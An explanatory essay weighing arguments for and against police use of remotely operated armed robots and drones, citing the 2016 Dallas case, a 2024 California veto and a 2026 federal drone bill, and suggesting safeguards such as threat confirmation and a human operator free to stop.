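Police base their case on situations in which someone must face an armed person. In Dallas in 2016, a gunman killed five officers before police sent in a robot that killed him. Good Authority's *This one chart shows what Americans believe about protests and police responses* reports that the police chief, David Brown, said, "Other options would have exposed the officers to grave danger."

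California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted a version of this argument in 2024, when he vetoed a bill against armed robots that both chambers had passed unanimously. In a statement quoted by Police Magazine, he wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of a building with less-lethal force. A federal bill from 2026 would go further by setting up a trial of drones with non-lethal devices for emergencies such as shootings and hostage-taking. The office of Senator Jim Justice, who sponsored the bill, says the drones would protect officers without deadly force.

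Supporters of bans, such as Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, whom CBS News interviewed, share the Policing Project's fear that distance makes force too easy. Less-lethal weapons add to this worry because they could end up hurting more people. Few commanders would order another explosion like the one in Dallas, but many might approve a burst of pepper spray. The police argument is strongest for a siege, where officers know who the suspect is and have time to talk, and much weaker for a drone that flies to every report of a gun.

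An exception for imminent threats, like the one in Massachusetts, seems a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the information police have when they use it. A gun alert from a school reports the kind of emergency the exception is meant to cover. If the alert is false, the law would permit the robot when it is most likely to hurt someone harmless. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by requiring police to confirm the threat through another source before a machine uses force, and by requiring that the person at the controls can see the suspect and is free to stop.
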